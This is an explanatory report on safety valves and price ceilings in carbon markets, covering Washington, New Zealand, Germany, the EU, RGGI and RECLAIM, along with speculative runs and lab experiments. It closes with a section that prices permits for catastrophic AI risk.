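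A common ceiling price would still leave governments with different rules for the money they collect at the ceiling. Suppose a cold winter raises emissions in Washington and the price reaches $102.52 everywhere. A Washington utility buys an allowance from a California refinery, and the refinery replaces it with a ceiling unit from CARB. The extra ton comes from Washington, but the payment goes to California, which no longer has to match that ton with emission cuts. Washington must match each ceiling unit with a ton of cuts, but only for units it sells, so its rule would not apply. A linked market can therefore lose the benefit of one government's rule if another government has none.

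The link also makes a ceiling sale much less likely, because CARB would first have to sell the roughly 248 million allowances in its reserve and ceiling stock, about five times Washington's yearly cap.

### New Zealand's fixed fee and its reserve

New Zealand first tried an unlimited ceiling and later a limited reserve. From 2010, a company could pay the government NZ$25 instead of surrendering a unit, as New Zealand calls its allowances. The market had no cap at the time, so the fee limited the cost of emitting without breaking any promised total. Until 2017, most companies owed only one unit for every two tons, so their effective ceiling was NZ$12.50 a ton.

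For several years few companies had a reason to pay the fee, since they could use foreign credits that cost much less. The government stopped accepting those credits in 2015, and by 2018 the market price had climbed to about NZ$25. Even companies that already held enough units then had a reason to pay the fee. A company that owed 100 units and held 100 could pay NZ$2,500, keep its units, and sell them for NZ$5,000 if the price later reached NZ$50. Murray and colleagues had expected this stockpiling.

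Emitters could therefore use the fee more than any shortage of units required, and each payment left one more unit in private hands to cover later emissions. The government raised the fee to NZ$35 for 2020 emissions and then abolished it.

In 2021 New Zealand limited the number of units, began regular auctions and set up a reserve that it sold within those auctions, as RGGI does. The reserve held 7 million units in 2021, with a trigger price of NZ$50. The September auction sold all of them and still settled at NZ$53.85. For 2022 the government raised the trigger to NZ$70 and provided another 7 million units. Those also sold out, and the September 2022 auction settled at NZ$85.40.

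If reserve units take the total above the government's limit, New Zealand's law requires the government to match them with equal emission cuts elsewhere. The government sells the units first and finds the cuts later, so a sale does not prove that any cuts exist. It has also reduced later auctions to shrink the stock of units that companies hold, which is similar to RGGI's adjustments for banked allowances.

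In December 2022 ministers rejected advice from the Climate Change Commission, an independent public body, to raise the trigger price steeply, and set it at about NZ$81 for 2023. Market prices then fell sharply. A group of climate lawyers challenged the decision in court, and in July 2023 the government agreed to reconsider. It raised the trigger to NZ$173 and added a second tier at NZ$216. None of the four auctions in 2023 sold any units. Unit prices have never come near the new triggers, so companies are unlikely to use the reserve.

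### Germany's fixed price for fuels

Germany's national market began in 2021 and covers companies that sell fuels for heating and transport. For the first five years the government sold them as many certificates as they needed at that year's price.

Certificates were valid only for emissions in the year of issue, except for a small amount that companies could buy late at the old price, so companies could not stock up before the price rose, as companies in New Zealand could. The fixed price was easy to change for political reasons. When energy prices jumped in 2022, the government cancelled the increase planned for 2023 and left the price at €30. For 2026, the law replaced the fixed price with auctions at prices between €55 and €65.

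Excess emissions still had consequences, but for the German government instead of the fuel companies. European law gives each member state a yearly limit on emissions outside the main EU carbon market, including those from cars, heating and farms. Germany must halve these emissions between 2005 and 2030. If it exceeds its limit, it can use savings from earlier years, borrow a little from later ones, or buy spare allocations from other member states. If these don't cover the excess, the EU adds the remaining tons, plus 8%, to Germany's emissions total for the next year.

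Suppose German drivers and households emit 10 million tons more than the country's limit. Fuel companies buy 10 million more certificates at the usual price, and the government must find allocations to cover the extra 10 million tons. The European limit holds if other countries have enough to sell. Taxpayers cover the difference if those allocations cost more than the certificates brought in. The make-good rule therefore applies to the government rather than to fuel companies, and the EU checks compliance for 2021–2025 only in 2027.

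### The trigger in the EU's second market

The EU is planning a separate market for road transport, buildings and small industry, which will largely replace national schemes such as Germany's. Its reserve holds 600 million allowances on top of the cap. If the average price stays above €45 (in 2020 prices) for two months, the reserve releases 20 million of them. Larger releases follow if the price doubles or triples within a few months.

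The design does not guarantee a price of €45, though people often describe that figure as a price cap. The market's cap will be about 1 billion allowances a year, so one release adds roughly 2%. In the three-firm market, adding two allowances to 100 lowers the price from $60 to $58. Real fuel users may respond less to prices than those firms, so the same release could lower the price by more. Even so, the price could stay well above €45.

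The trigger has never operated. The EU has delayed the market's start from 2027 to 2028, after several governments worried about the cost to households. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed larger releases of allowances to strengthen the price protection before trading begins.

### The cases compared

| Design | Automatic? | Limited? | Inside or outside the cap | Tons added to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
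| Washington's reserve | Yes, but officials choose quantities and tiers | Yes | Inside, partly borrowed from later years | None; companies bought 18.1 million from within it |
| Washington's ceiling units | Yes, once the reserve is empty | No | Outside, with a ton-for-ton duty | None sold |
| New Zealand's fixed fee | Yes | No | No cap existed | One for each unit that companies paid to avoid surrendering |
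| New Zealand's reserve, 2021–22 | Yes | Yes, 7 million a year | Outside, with a duty to match | 14 million, less any that the government recovers |
| Germany's fixed price | Yes | No | No fixed total; EU limits bind the government | None to the EU limit if Germany covers its excess |
| EU second market | Yes | Yes, 20 million a release at the €45 trigger | Outside | None yet |

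## Do buyers act differently when they know extra permits are coming?

A limited reserve can change buyers' behaviour in two ways. If they expect the price to pass the trigger, they should buy the whole reserve at once and save the permits they do not need. They may also bid higher to make the reserve open. Economists have modelled both effects and tested parts of them in experiments with students trading for real money. The predictions can also be checked against RGGI's auctions, where the reserve has sold out in the first auction of every year since 2024.

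### A run on the reserve

Suppose the three firms face two bad years. Their uncontrolled emissions are 150 tons each year and the cap is 100, so the price without a reserve is $50. The regulator creates a reserve of 15 allowances to cover both years, with a trigger price of $40. At that price the firms cut 40 tons a year and need 10 extra allowances a year, so the reserve holds 50% more than they need for the first year.

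If firms bought only what they needed each year, they would take 10 allowances from the reserve in the first year and leave 5 for the second, when the price would be $45. But anyone who foresees that price can buy an allowance at $40, save it and gain $5. Everybody tries to do this, and the reserve sells out on the first day. Firms then have 215 allowances for 300 tons of uncontrolled emissions over the two years. Ignoring interest, the cheapest plan is to cut 42.5 tons each year, so the price is $42.50 from the start.

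| Reserve and buyers | Sold in year 1 | Year 1 price | Year 2 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 allowances, firms buy only what they need | 10 | $40 | $45 |
| 15 allowances, buyers look ahead | 15 | $42.50 | $42.50 |
| 20 allowances | 10 to 20 | $40 | $40 |

Economists call such a run a speculative attack. Stephen Salant and Dale Henderson analysed it in a 1978 article on the price of gold, and Salant extended it to uncertain conditions in 1983. Other economists have used the idea to explain currency crises.

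The run doesn't add emissions, which total 215 tons whether or not buyers look ahead. It slightly lowers the cost of the cuts, from about $1,813 to $1,806, because firms spread them evenly. It does harm if the second year turns out worse than expected, because the regulator has nothing left to sell. To hold the price at $40, the regulator would have needed 20 allowances, enough to cover the whole shortage buyers could foresee.

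Who profits depends on the sale rules. Washington sells reserve allowances at a fixed price, so in this example its buyers would gain $2.50 on each one. In RGGI, all winning bidders pay the clearing price, so the states would collect the $2.50 instead.

### Why a reserve that looks big enough can fail

Carbon markets make runs more likely because firms can wait until a deadline to surrender allowances for their emissions. In RGGI and California, that deadline comes at the end of a period of about three years, although California requires part of the total earlier. Hasegawa and Salant (2014) showed in *Cap-and-Trade Programs under Delayed Compliance* that ignoring this delay in a forecast can make a reserve look much safer than it is.

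Their example has a three-year period, a $25 ceiling backed by a limited reserve, and interest of 1.5% a quarter. If firms surrendered allowances continuously, the price would reach $25 in the fourth quarter and stay there while the reserve sold steadily. But firms don't have to surrender allowances until the deadline. If the price stayed at $25, no firm would buy earlier, since that would tie up money for no gain. They would all try to buy on the last day, and the reserve could not cover them.

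The price must therefore rise at the interest rate for the whole period. It starts lower than the economist expected and reaches $25 in the seventh quarter. Buyers then buy the entire reserve at once, and the price keeps rising, to about $27 by the deadline. To prevent this, the reserve would have to be large enough for the price to start near $21 and reach $25 only on the last day.

If buyers are certain to empty the reserve, the price path depends only on the total number of allowances, so moving some between the ordinary supply and the reserve doesn't change it. A small change in the trigger doesn't change the price path either, but it does move the date of the run.

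Hasegawa and Salant's model has no uncertainty, so the price can exceed the ceiling only by the interest that builds up. In March 2026, RGGI's price was 37% above the trigger in the auction that emptied the reserve. In the model, the reserve can still sell out as soon as it opens if the market price is already above the trigger. RGGI refills its reserve each January, so its first auction of the year can easily meet that condition.

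RGGI's first release of reserve allowances, in March 2014, looked like a run on the reserve. Hasegawa and Salant note that speculators bought 55% of the allowances in that auction, compared with 22% in the previous 22 auctions. But the states had also just cut the cap, which gave investors another reason to buy.

Prices after the early releases fit the theory less well. The auction after the March 2014 release cleared at $5.02, about 25% above the $4.00 that everybody had paid, and the price rose by about 25% again after the September 2015 release, from $6.02 to $7.50. If investors had competed fully for the reserve, they would have bid its price up until little profit remained, so in both years buyers either underestimated later demand or held back their bids. The pattern had changed by 2025, when the auction after the release cleared 13 cents lower.

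Hasegawa and Salant also found a flaw in California's rule that unsold allowances return to auction only after two consecutive auctions have cleared above the price floor. If buyers expect the allowances to return, they bid less, the auctions fail to clear above the floor, and the allowances don't return. If buyers expect them not to return, they bid more, both auctions clear above the floor, and the allowances return. When enough allowances are at stake, no price is consistent with what buyers expect. Hasegawa and Salant proposed offering unsold allowances in the last auction of each period regardless of earlier results. The problem did not arise in 2026, when some allowances went unsold in February and the May and August auctions both cleared above the floor.

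### Bidding to open a reserve

In an auction where all winners pay the same price, a large buyer has a reason to bid less than an allowance is worth to it, because a lower bid on its last few allowances may lower the price of all the others. Khezr and MacKenzie (2018), in *Permit market auctions with allowance reserves*, found that a reserve can reverse this incentive. Raising the price to the trigger releases more allowances, and the extra supply may be worth the higher price to the buyer.

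Buyers could gain by bidding the price up to release the reserve, as RGGI's 2016 figures illustrate. The price floor was $2.10, the reserve's trigger price was $8, each auction offered about 15 million allowances, and the reserve held another 10 million. Suppose an allowance is worth $20 to every bidder. If the bidders keep the price at the floor, they gain $17.90 on each of 15 million allowances, or about $269 million. If they bid it up to $8, they gain $12 on each of 25 million, or $300 million. They gain more by bidding the price up whenever an allowance is worth more than $16.85 to them.

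Khezr and MacKenzie concluded that RGGI should drop the reserve in its current form and offer either the smaller or the larger quantity. If it offered all 25 million allowances at once, the same bidders could pay the floor price and gain about $448 million. But this comparison assumes that bidders could keep the price at the floor without the reserve, and RGGI's price had begun to climb two auctions before the reserve became available. Firms in the comparison also get the extra 10 million allowances in every auction, even when there is no shortage, so emissions could be higher.

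The model predicts that buyers will either leave the reserve alone or take all of it, and that the price will never exceed the trigger. The two releases before the article appeared fitted both predictions, except that the 2015 price was two cents above the trigger. RGGI has had six more releases since then, counting the September 2026 sale of the small separate reserve that Virginia brought when it rejoined. In 2021 and 2023, buyers took only part of the reserve. In March 2025, March 2026 and September 2026, when Virginia's reserve sold out, the price finished well above the trigger. Only the March 2024 release came close to the model's predictions, with the whole reserve sold and the price eight cents above the trigger.

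The model leaves out banking and resale, which probably explains much of the failure. A bidder that holds back in a real auction loses allowances to rivals, who can keep them for years or sell them at a profit.

With a hard ceiling, a large buyer can have a similar motive. Hasegawa and Salant report that the economist Andrew Stocking showed in 2012 that firms may buy from the government at the ceiling even when the market price is lower. Suppose a firm needs 50 allowances and the market price is $38. It buys five from the government at $40, which adds five to the supply and lowers the market price to $33. It then buys the other 45 for $1,485 and spends $1,685 in all, instead of $1,900. This works only if the firm is large enough to move the price and the ceiling is not far above the market price. California's rules block it by allowing sales at the ceiling only once the reserve is empty.

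### Students trading permits

In a laboratory, researchers can run the same market with and without a reserve, which they cannot do with RGGI. They can change one rule at a time, and they know exactly what each permit is worth to each trader.

Perkis, Cason and Tyner (2012; journal version 2016) recruited 128 Purdue University undergraduates, in 16 sessions of eight, for *An Experimental Investigation of Hard and Soft Price Ceilings*. Each student ran a firm that had to cut or hold permits for 10 units of pollution per round. Students could not save permits between rounds. They played 14 rounds, including two for practice, and earned about $27 on average. The instructions called the permits "coupons" and didn't mention pollution.

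The experimenters gave out 40 permits a round. In some sessions they gave out half at first and held the other half for a second market. If students ignored the second half, the first market should have settled at $123. If they planned for it, the price should have been $85.

| Rule | Average price in the last five rounds |
|---|---|
| All 40 permits at once | $76 |
| Hard ceiling at $85 | $85 |
| Half held back, no minimum price | $92 |
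| Half held back, minimum price of $85 in the second market | $103 |

With both the reserve and the minimum price, permits traded about $18 above the target, so the reserve achieved only about half the expected reduction from $123. Without the minimum price, students started at about $104 and learned to trade nearer the target, but with it their prices barely changed. Perkis and colleagues suggest that holders of spare permits refused to sell for less because they knew that prices in the second market could not fall below $85. Compared with an efficient market, sellers gained 31% more from trading and buyers gained only half as much.

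That result is weak evidence about RGGI, where the states sell the reserve themselves in the same auction. Perkis and colleagues instead gave the reserve permits to the traders, who could ask any price above the minimum. They also made the reserve half of all permits to magnify the effects. The finding is more relevant to markets that give many allowances away and sell the reserve separately, as California does. The hard ceiling worked as designed, but in only one session with eight students, who had no way to stockpile permits at the ceiling price.

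A second experiment copied RGGI's rules more closely. Friesen, Gangadharan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind your Ps and Qs!*, put 136 students at the University of Queensland into groups of four, and each group held 25 auctions. Each student could buy up to two permits, with a value drawn at random between 0 and 10 Australian dollars. In the standard version, the computer offered four permits. It added up to two more if the price would otherwise rise above an upper trigger, and withheld up to two if the price would otherwise fall below a lower trigger. Each of the other versions changed one feature.

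| Version | Ordinary sale | Reserve on top | Lower and upper triggers | Average price | Average number sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 2 | $3.33 and $6.66 | $4.45 | 3.9 |
| Cheaper upper trigger | 4 | 2 | $3.33 and $5.00 | $4.13 | 4.3 |
| Cheaper lower trigger | 4 | 2 | $2.00 and $6.66 | $3.76 | 4.0 |
| Smaller reserve | 5 | 1 | $3.33 and $6.66 | $4.02 | 4.5 |
| Larger reserve | 3 | 3 | $3.33 and $6.66 | $5.08 | 3.2 |

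Prices clustered at the two triggers in every version. Some of this was deliberate, since 23% of the students mentioned the triggers when they described their strategy. But Friesen and colleagues calculated that prices would have clustered there even if every student had bid the true value, because each reserve was large compared with the ordinary sale, so clustering is not by itself evidence of strategic bidding. Lowering the upper trigger reduced the price only a little, and the effect was not statistically significant in one of their two tests.

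The last two rows differ from Hasegawa and Salant's result that moving permits between the ordinary sale and the reserve changes nothing. In the laboratory, moving one permit from the ordinary sale into the reserve raised the price by 62 cents and reduced sales by 0.7 permits, even though the maximum supply was still six. Both results can be right, because Hasegawa and Salant assume buyers will certainly empty the reserve, whereas the students often left some or all of it unsold. A regulator that moves permits into a reserve therefore raises prices in ordinary years but makes little difference to them when everybody expects a long shortage.

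With only four bidders, one student could easily change the price. A single bidder has much less influence in RGGI, which had 52 bidders in March 2026. The students also could not bank or resell permits, so the experiment cannot show whether buyers would rush to buy from a reserve before it ran out. The experiment is more useful for understanding Washington's March 2026 auction, which settled exactly at the trigger price, because the students' bids suggest that a published trigger can attract bids even when it offers little reward.

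### Experiments with banking and collars

Some experiments have let traders save, or "bank", permits. *Elements of emission market design* tested California's tiered reserve together with its limits on how many allowances one company may hold. Tight limits greatly reduced banking, which made the market less efficient and prices more variable. Holding limits are one way to stop investors from buying up a reserve, but they also restrict saving for a shortage, because the traders who might do the first are also the ones who do the second. Mihut (2016), in *Cost Uncertainty in Experimental Emissions Markets and Price Control*, likewise found that letting traders bank and borrow permits made prices flatter.

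*Price and quantity collars for stabilizing emission allowance prices* (Holt and Shobe, 2016) compares two ways of adjusting supply when individual firms and the whole market face random shocks. A price collar sets a minimum auction price and releases a limited reserve of allowances when prices are high. A quantity collar, modelled on the EU's Market Stability Reserve, withholds allowances when companies hold too many spare ones and releases them when they hold too few. The price collar increased the total gains from the market and steadied prices, and the quantity collar did not do as well.

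Khezr and MacKenzie cite the same experiment as evidence that soft ceilings often perform poorly. Both readings can be right if most of the benefit came from the floor. Economists had already found in simulations that the floor provides much of a collar's benefit.

Burtraw, Holt and colleagues (2022) have since proposed replacing the fixed cap with a supply of permits that rises with the auction price. If the supply rose in many small steps, bidders would never be competing for a large block of extra permits at once, so they would have less reason to push the price up to a trigger. But buyers who expected a long shortage would still want to buy early.

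### Does a ceiling that nobody reaches still matter?

California has never sold an allowance from its reserve or at its ceiling, but the ceiling may still affect today's price. Suppose next year's price is equally likely to be $20 or $80. A saved allowance is then worth $50 on average, so nobody will sell one for much less today. If the government promises a ceiling of $60, the average falls to $40 and today's price falls with it. Firms then save fewer allowances, which raises next year's price a little. If next year's price turns out to be $20, the ceiling goes unused, but it has already lowered today's price and raised emissions. A limited reserve that could only lower the $80 price to $70 would have half the effect.

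The best laboratory evidence on this concerns price floors, which affect prices in the opposite direction. In *The Effects of Seemingly Nonbinding Price Floors*, Salant, Shobe and Uler built a two-period market and set floors below the current price. These floors could still make the price jump, and a hard floor raised it more than a soft one. Floors so low that they should have had no effect had none. In an earlier presentation, Salant and colleagues pointed out that raising a soft floor had also raised the market price in Holt and Shobe's experiments, even though the price was already above the floor.

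*Price controls and banking in emissions trading* (Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon, 2014) is the closest test for ceilings. When participants could bank permits and had no price limits, early prices were high and then fell. Adding price limits lowered the early prices and made them steadier, which is consistent with traders having saved permits for fear of a spike. According to Perkis and colleagues, an earlier version of the work found that the hard ceiling was responsible for most of the added stability.

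Expectations may not be the only cause. In 1981 the economists Mark Isaac and Charles Plott found that a ceiling above the market price lowered bids in a laboratory market, most strongly among inexperienced traders. *Double Auction Dynamics* reproduced many such effects with simulated traders that had no strategy. A ceiling rules out some high offers but no low ones, which can lower the average price while prices are still settling. This effect should fade over years of trading, whereas the effect of expectations should last.

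In California, the size of the effect depends on how likely traders think the price would be to exceed the ceiling if there were none. If they saw a 5% chance that the price would reach $200 in today's terms without a ceiling, the ceiling of $102.52 would lower the current price of around $33 by about $5. If they saw no chance of the price exceeding $102.52, the ceiling would not affect the current price.

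Investment should respond in the same way as the price. In the example with prices of $20 or $80, a project that cuts emissions for $45 a ton is worth building when allowances average $50 but not when they average $40. The ceiling can therefore stop the project even if the price never reaches it. Laboratory work has tested only the opposite case, a price floor. Cason, Stranlund and de Vries (2023) found that participants invested significantly more in cutting emissions when there was a floor. Permit prices also stopped responding to investment and to emissions shocks, which suggests that the floor was setting the price. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a price limit changes investment when it is setting the price, and weaker evidence about a limit that the price is far from reaching.

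## Do caps without an automatic valve hold?

Companies that buy permits have to guess whether officials will keep the cap once it becomes expensive. Because of that doubt, the best argument for safety valves is that a cap without one may last only until the price spikes, when officials suspend it, exempt the worst-hit industry or repeal the law. A valve written into the rules allows some extra tons of emissions when prices are high, but on this view it protects the limit better than a strict cap that officials abandon.

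Borenstein and colleagues argue that if companies respond only weakly to any price politicians would accept, a shortage of allowances could push an unlimited price far above that level. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, argued that people should openly debate how much they are willing to pay, and that governments could set a price ceiling based on the answer.

The three-firm market shows how likely a suspension must be for the defence to work. In the cold year, unlimited sales at $40 put emissions 20 tons over the cap, while suspending the cap puts them 60 tons over. A valve that is certain to prevent a suspension therefore lowers expected emissions if the chance of suspension without it is more than one in three. If there is still a one-in-ten chance that officials suspend the cap at $40, the expected excess with the valve rises to 24 tons, and the chance of suspension without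 it must be more than 40% for the valve to lower expected emissions.

### Power plants leave the Los Angeles market

The clearest example supporting the defence is RECLAIM, a market in permits to emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The South Coast Air Quality Management District (AQMD), the air regulator for the Los Angeles area, opened it in 1994. It gave several hundred factories, refineries and power plants fewer permits each year until 2003. Each permit was valid for one year, so companies could not save permits for a shortage.

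Early on, the district issued far more permits than companies needed. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District's Regional Clean* (2002) put the initial allocations at 40–60% above actual emissions. Permits for the current year cost $26 a ton in 1994 and only $451 in 1998. Companies bought them instead of installing pollution controls, and by 1998 they were investing in controls at about a fifth of the rate the district had projected.

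In the summer of 2000 California ran short of electricity. Drought in the Northwest had cut the supply of hydropower, and companies brought old boilers with few pollution controls back into use. Power plants emitted 6,788 tons that year, almost three times the 2,302 tons of permits the district had originally given them. They could afford to buy more permits because the newly deregulated electricity market paid every generator according to the highest bid.

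Permits for 2000 sold for an average of $4,284 a ton in 1999. In 2000 they averaged more than $45,000, according to South Coast AQMD's *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001), although its cover letter gives about $39,000. The price peaked in February 2001 at $62 a pound, or $124,000 a ton, according to South Coast AQMD's *Progress Report on Installation of NOx Control Equipment at RECLAIM Facilities* (2003).

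RECLAIM had a written trigger at an average price of $15,000 a ton, but reaching it only obliged the district's staff to review the market and propose changes. They considered an emergency price cap, a two-year delay to the cuts and a return to conventional regulation. In May 2001, almost a year after prices began rising sharply, the district's board barred power plants from buying permits and ordered them to install pollution controls by the end of 2003.

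Power plants could now pay $7.50 a pound for emissions beyond their permits, about an eighth of the peak price. Under terms published by CAISO (2001), California's grid operator, a plant had to use up its own permits first. The district also deducted the excess tons from the plant's permits for the next two years. It spent the fees on emission cuts elsewhere, such as cleaner engines for boats, and those cuts could later replace the deducted permits. Four power companies used the scheme in 2001 and none did afterwards.

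Luong, Chau and colleagues (2005), in the district's annual audit, compared emissions with the permits available.

| Year | Permits (tons) | Emissions (tons) | Emissions against permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 21,013 | 20,775 | 238 under |
| 2000 | 17,197 | 20,491 | 3,294 over |
| 2001 | 15,693 | 15,721 | 28 over |
| 2002 | 14,044 | 10,943 | 3,101 under |
| 2003 | 12,484 | 9,942 | 2,542 under |

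Emissions exceeded the cap by 19% in 2000. Over the four years from 2000 to 2003 they were 2,321 tons below the combined cap for those years, but that did little to make up for the excess in 2000, because smog depends on what companies emit on a particular day. By 2003 power plants emitted only 684 tons, because they had installed pollution controls and were generating less electricity. The permit price had fallen below $1 a pound.

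The improvised fee came to $15,000 a ton, the level at which the old rule had called for a review. If the district had sold extra permits at that price from the start, emissions in 2000 would probably have been about the same or slightly higher, because power plants had no quick way to cut them. But the district would have collected about $49 million for the 3,294 excess tons, and other factories would have known the maximum price they could face.

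A valve at $15,000 a ton would also have preserved most of the incentive to install controls. The district's list of applications includes equipment for two gas turbines at Equilon, an oil company, that would cut emissions for about $1,900 a ton. Controls on four engines at Southern California Edison, a utility, would cost about $2,700 a ton. Controls at some power plants cost more, such as about $21,500 a ton for Burbank's boilers. A $15,000 valve would not have led to those controls, but the board's order did.

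EPA also found that many companies had put off installing controls because they expected the district to bail them out or dissolve the market. It suggested announcing a plan for price spikes in advance, such as a fee of $8 a pound, so that companies would know they would have to pay at least that much in a shortage and could invest accordingly.

RECLAIM is weaker evidence about how much a suspension raises emissions. The district replaced power plants' permits with a fee, a debt and an order to install equipment, so the plants could never pollute freely. If officials in the three-firm market responded to the cold year by improvising a $30 fee instead of lifting the cap, emissions would be 30 tons over the cap instead of 60. The $40 valve would then lower expected emissions only if the chance of officials stepping in this way were more than two in three.

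### Valves that officials choose to open

A government can also write a price trigger into law but let officials decide whether to release more permits. The United Kingdom did this when it opened its own carbon market in 2021, after leaving the EU's. If the average price stays above a set level for three months in a row, the UK ETS Authority, made up of the four UK governments, may move permits between auctions or release more, but does not have to.

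The price met that condition within a year, but in December 2021 the UK ETS Authority announced that it would not release any allowances (UK ETS Authority, 2021). The October, November and December averages were also above the January trigger of £56.58, and the Authority again decided against a release (UK ETS Authority, 2022). It called the second decision "finely balanced" and acknowledged public concern about energy prices (New Power, 2022). It explained that prices were responding to "fundamental market drivers" (Euronews, 2022).

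That reasoning rules out the situation economists designed the valve for. In the three-firm market, the $60 price in the cold year also reflects fundamentals, because cuts really are expensive. An authority that releases permits only when fundamentals don't explain the price guards against speculation or manipulation, and companies facing a true shortage should expect no help from it.

The cap still held. The UK released no extra permits when the price approached £100 in August 2022, and by early 2024 permits cost less than £40. The government subsidized energy bills directly, which did not require adding permits. High gas prices caused most of the rise in bills, so extra permits would not have helped households much.

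The EU's main market had a similar test. An older version of *Article 29a Measures in the event of excessive price fluctuations* required the European Commission to call a committee meeting if the price stayed above three times its average of the previous two years for more than six months. The EU could then act only if market fundamentals did not explain the rise. Prices climbed steeply in 2021 and 2022, but not enough to meet the price condition.

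Since June 2023 the release has been automatic. If the six-month average price exceeds 2.4 times the average of the previous two years, the EU must release 75 million allowances, about 5% of the 2023 cap, according to Better Regulation's *Article 29a Measures in the event of excessive price fluctuations* (2023), which reproduces the current law. University of Hamburg researchers point out that such triggers respond to a change in the price. The rule therefore limits how fast the price can rise but sets no maximum. If allowances had averaged €80 over the previous two years, the trigger would be €192, so a rise to €150 would release nothing. After two years at €150, the trigger would be €360.

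The EU made its largest recent intervention without using this trigger. In May 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Commission proposed raising €20 billion from allowances for REPowerEU, its plan to stop using Russian fossil fuels. It first wanted to sell allowances from the market's stability reserve, many of which the EU would otherwise have cancelled. Governments and the European Parliament chose instead to take €8 billion worth from the auctions planned for 2027–2030 and the rest from a fund for clean technology. Sales began in 2023.

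The EU took the extra allowances from later auctions, so the cap formally stayed the same. But a fixed revenue target makes the EU sell more allowances when the price is low, whereas a safety valve releases more when the price is high. To raise €20 billion, the EU has to sell 250 million allowances at €80 each, or 333 million at €60. Officials changed the supply because they needed money, and a price ceiling would not have removed that need.

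### Exits and repeals

Opponents of a carbon market nearly always argue that it costs too much. But the record does not show governments leaving when permits are expensive and staying when they are cheap, as we would expect if high prices caused repeals.

Virginia joined RGGI in 2021. On the day he took office in January 2022, Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, ordered an exit, arguing that power companies passed the cost of allowances on to their customers. Allowances had sold for $13.00 at the latest auction. The state left at the end of 2023, when they cost $14.88. A judge ruled in 2024 that the exit was unlawful because the legislature had ordered the state to take part. After a Democrat won the governorship, Virginia returned in July 2026, although the price in the March auction had been $24.99. Cost was part of Youngkin's case, but the change of governor explains both decisions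 better than the price does.

Pennsylvania's power plants never had to buy an allowance. Governor Tom Wolf ordered the state to prepare to join RGGI in 2019. Opponents objected throughout to the expected price, warning of higher bills and lost jobs at coal plants, but the legal dispute was about who had the power to impose it. A court blocked the rule in 2022 and decided in 2023 that it was a tax, which only the legislature could impose. Governor Josh Shapiro signed the repeal in November 2025 as part of a deal to end a long budget dispute.

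Ontario cancelled its market in July 2018, days after Doug Ford became premier on a promise of cheaper petrol. Its last auction, held jointly with California and Québec, had settled at US$14.65, 12 cents above the price floor. Ontario also had a reserve of permits priced several times higher. A price spike cannot have caused the cancellation, though what permits added to petrol prices was central to Ford's campaign.

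New Jersey left RGGI in 2011, when allowances sold at the floor of $1.89. Governor Chris Christie called the programme a tax on electricity and complained that allowances were too cheap to change what companies did.

The defence of automatic valves is weakest in Australia's case. From 2012 the government sold companies as many permits as they needed at a fixed price, which began at A$23 a ton. The price therefore had a hard ceiling, with no cap on emissions, and nobody faced an unexpected price. Tony Abbott won the 2013 election on a promise to abolish the "carbon tax", and parliament repealed it in July 2014. A valve can protect a programme from a sudden shock, but voters may still reject the programme because they object to paying the ordinary price.

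### Strict caps that survived and valves that did not stay put

Some caps have held through high prices without an automatic release. In the US sulphur dioxide market, the price of an allowance rose from less than $200 in 2003 to about $1,600 at the end of 2005. It fell to around $500 during 2007 without the government selling extra allowances. In 2022, Poland asked for the EU's carbon market to be suspended, and in February 2023 the price there passed €100 for the first time. Two months later, the EU adopted a tighter cap, which cuts emissions by 62% from 2005 levels by 2030 instead of 43%.

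Together with RECLAIM and the United Kingdom, that makes four markets in which prices soared and no rule released permits automatically, and officials gave way in one. One in four is below the break-even chance of one in three in the three-firm example, but four well-known cases are far too few to establish a rate.

Sulphur dioxide companies had saved millions of allowances and had several years to respond. European companies had savings too. Companies in RECLAIM, the Los Angeles market, had one year's permits, no savings and a need for equipment that took months to install. Banking can therefore partly substitute for a valve, though EPA thought it would have made RECLAIM worse, because companies would have saved the surplus from the early years and delayed their controls even longer.

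Governments have also changed the valves they wrote into their rules. Washington's legislature cut its price ceiling by about 22%, Germany cancelled a planned rise in its fixed price, California dropped its requirement to match sales at the price ceiling with emission cuts, and RGGI's states agreed to a much larger reserve.

This weakens the defence, because we can doubt that officials will keep the valve as written just as we can doubt that they will keep the cap. Suppose they lower the ceiling in the three-firm market by 22%, from $40 to about $31. Emissions in the cold year then exceed the cap by 29 tons instead of 20. The valve then lowers expected emissions only if the chance of a full suspension without it is nearly one in two.

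## What would a safety valve on catastrophic AI risk have to cost, and could a breach be repaid?

Carbon regulators can base a ceiling price on the damage from one more ton. A regulator that sold extra AI risk would need to estimate the damage from a small increase in the probability of catastrophe. Suppose one risk permit lets a developer impose a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and the regulator charges the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the harm. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) similarly defines AI risk by weighting the harm from each possible outcome by its probability. The prices below are illustrative calculations unless attributed to a named source.

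### The price of one permit

US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. They estimate this from what people pay or accept for small changes in risk, such as the higher wages in dangerous jobs. At that value, a catastrophe that killed one million people would be a loss of $10 trillion, so a permit for a one-in-a-million chance of it would cost $10 million. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, the permit would cost $80 billion.

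| People killed | Price of one permit | Price of a 0.01% risk (100 permits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 330 million (the US population) | $3.3 billion | $330 billion |
| 8 billion | $80 billion | $8 trillion |

A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year could buy the 0.01% risk in the first row with about a week's revenue. The $8 trillion price in the last row would take 160 years' revenue. That is about a quarter of annual US output, based on the estimate by Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that 1% of output is more than $310 billion a year.

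The price of a permit depends far more on the number of deaths than on the value assigned to each life. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that the US Department of Transportation's figures for the value of a life in 2021 ranged from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top multiplies the price by about 2.4, while moving from a million deaths to eight billion multiplies it by 8,000. A regulator that sold a single kind of permit for every catastrophe would therefore charge far too little for the worst ones.

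In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017), Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie proposed charging in advance for the risk of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, by adding the expected cost of an accident to each experiment's budget. In one version, a public body would estimate the risk, put a monetary value on the expected deaths and charge the laboratory.

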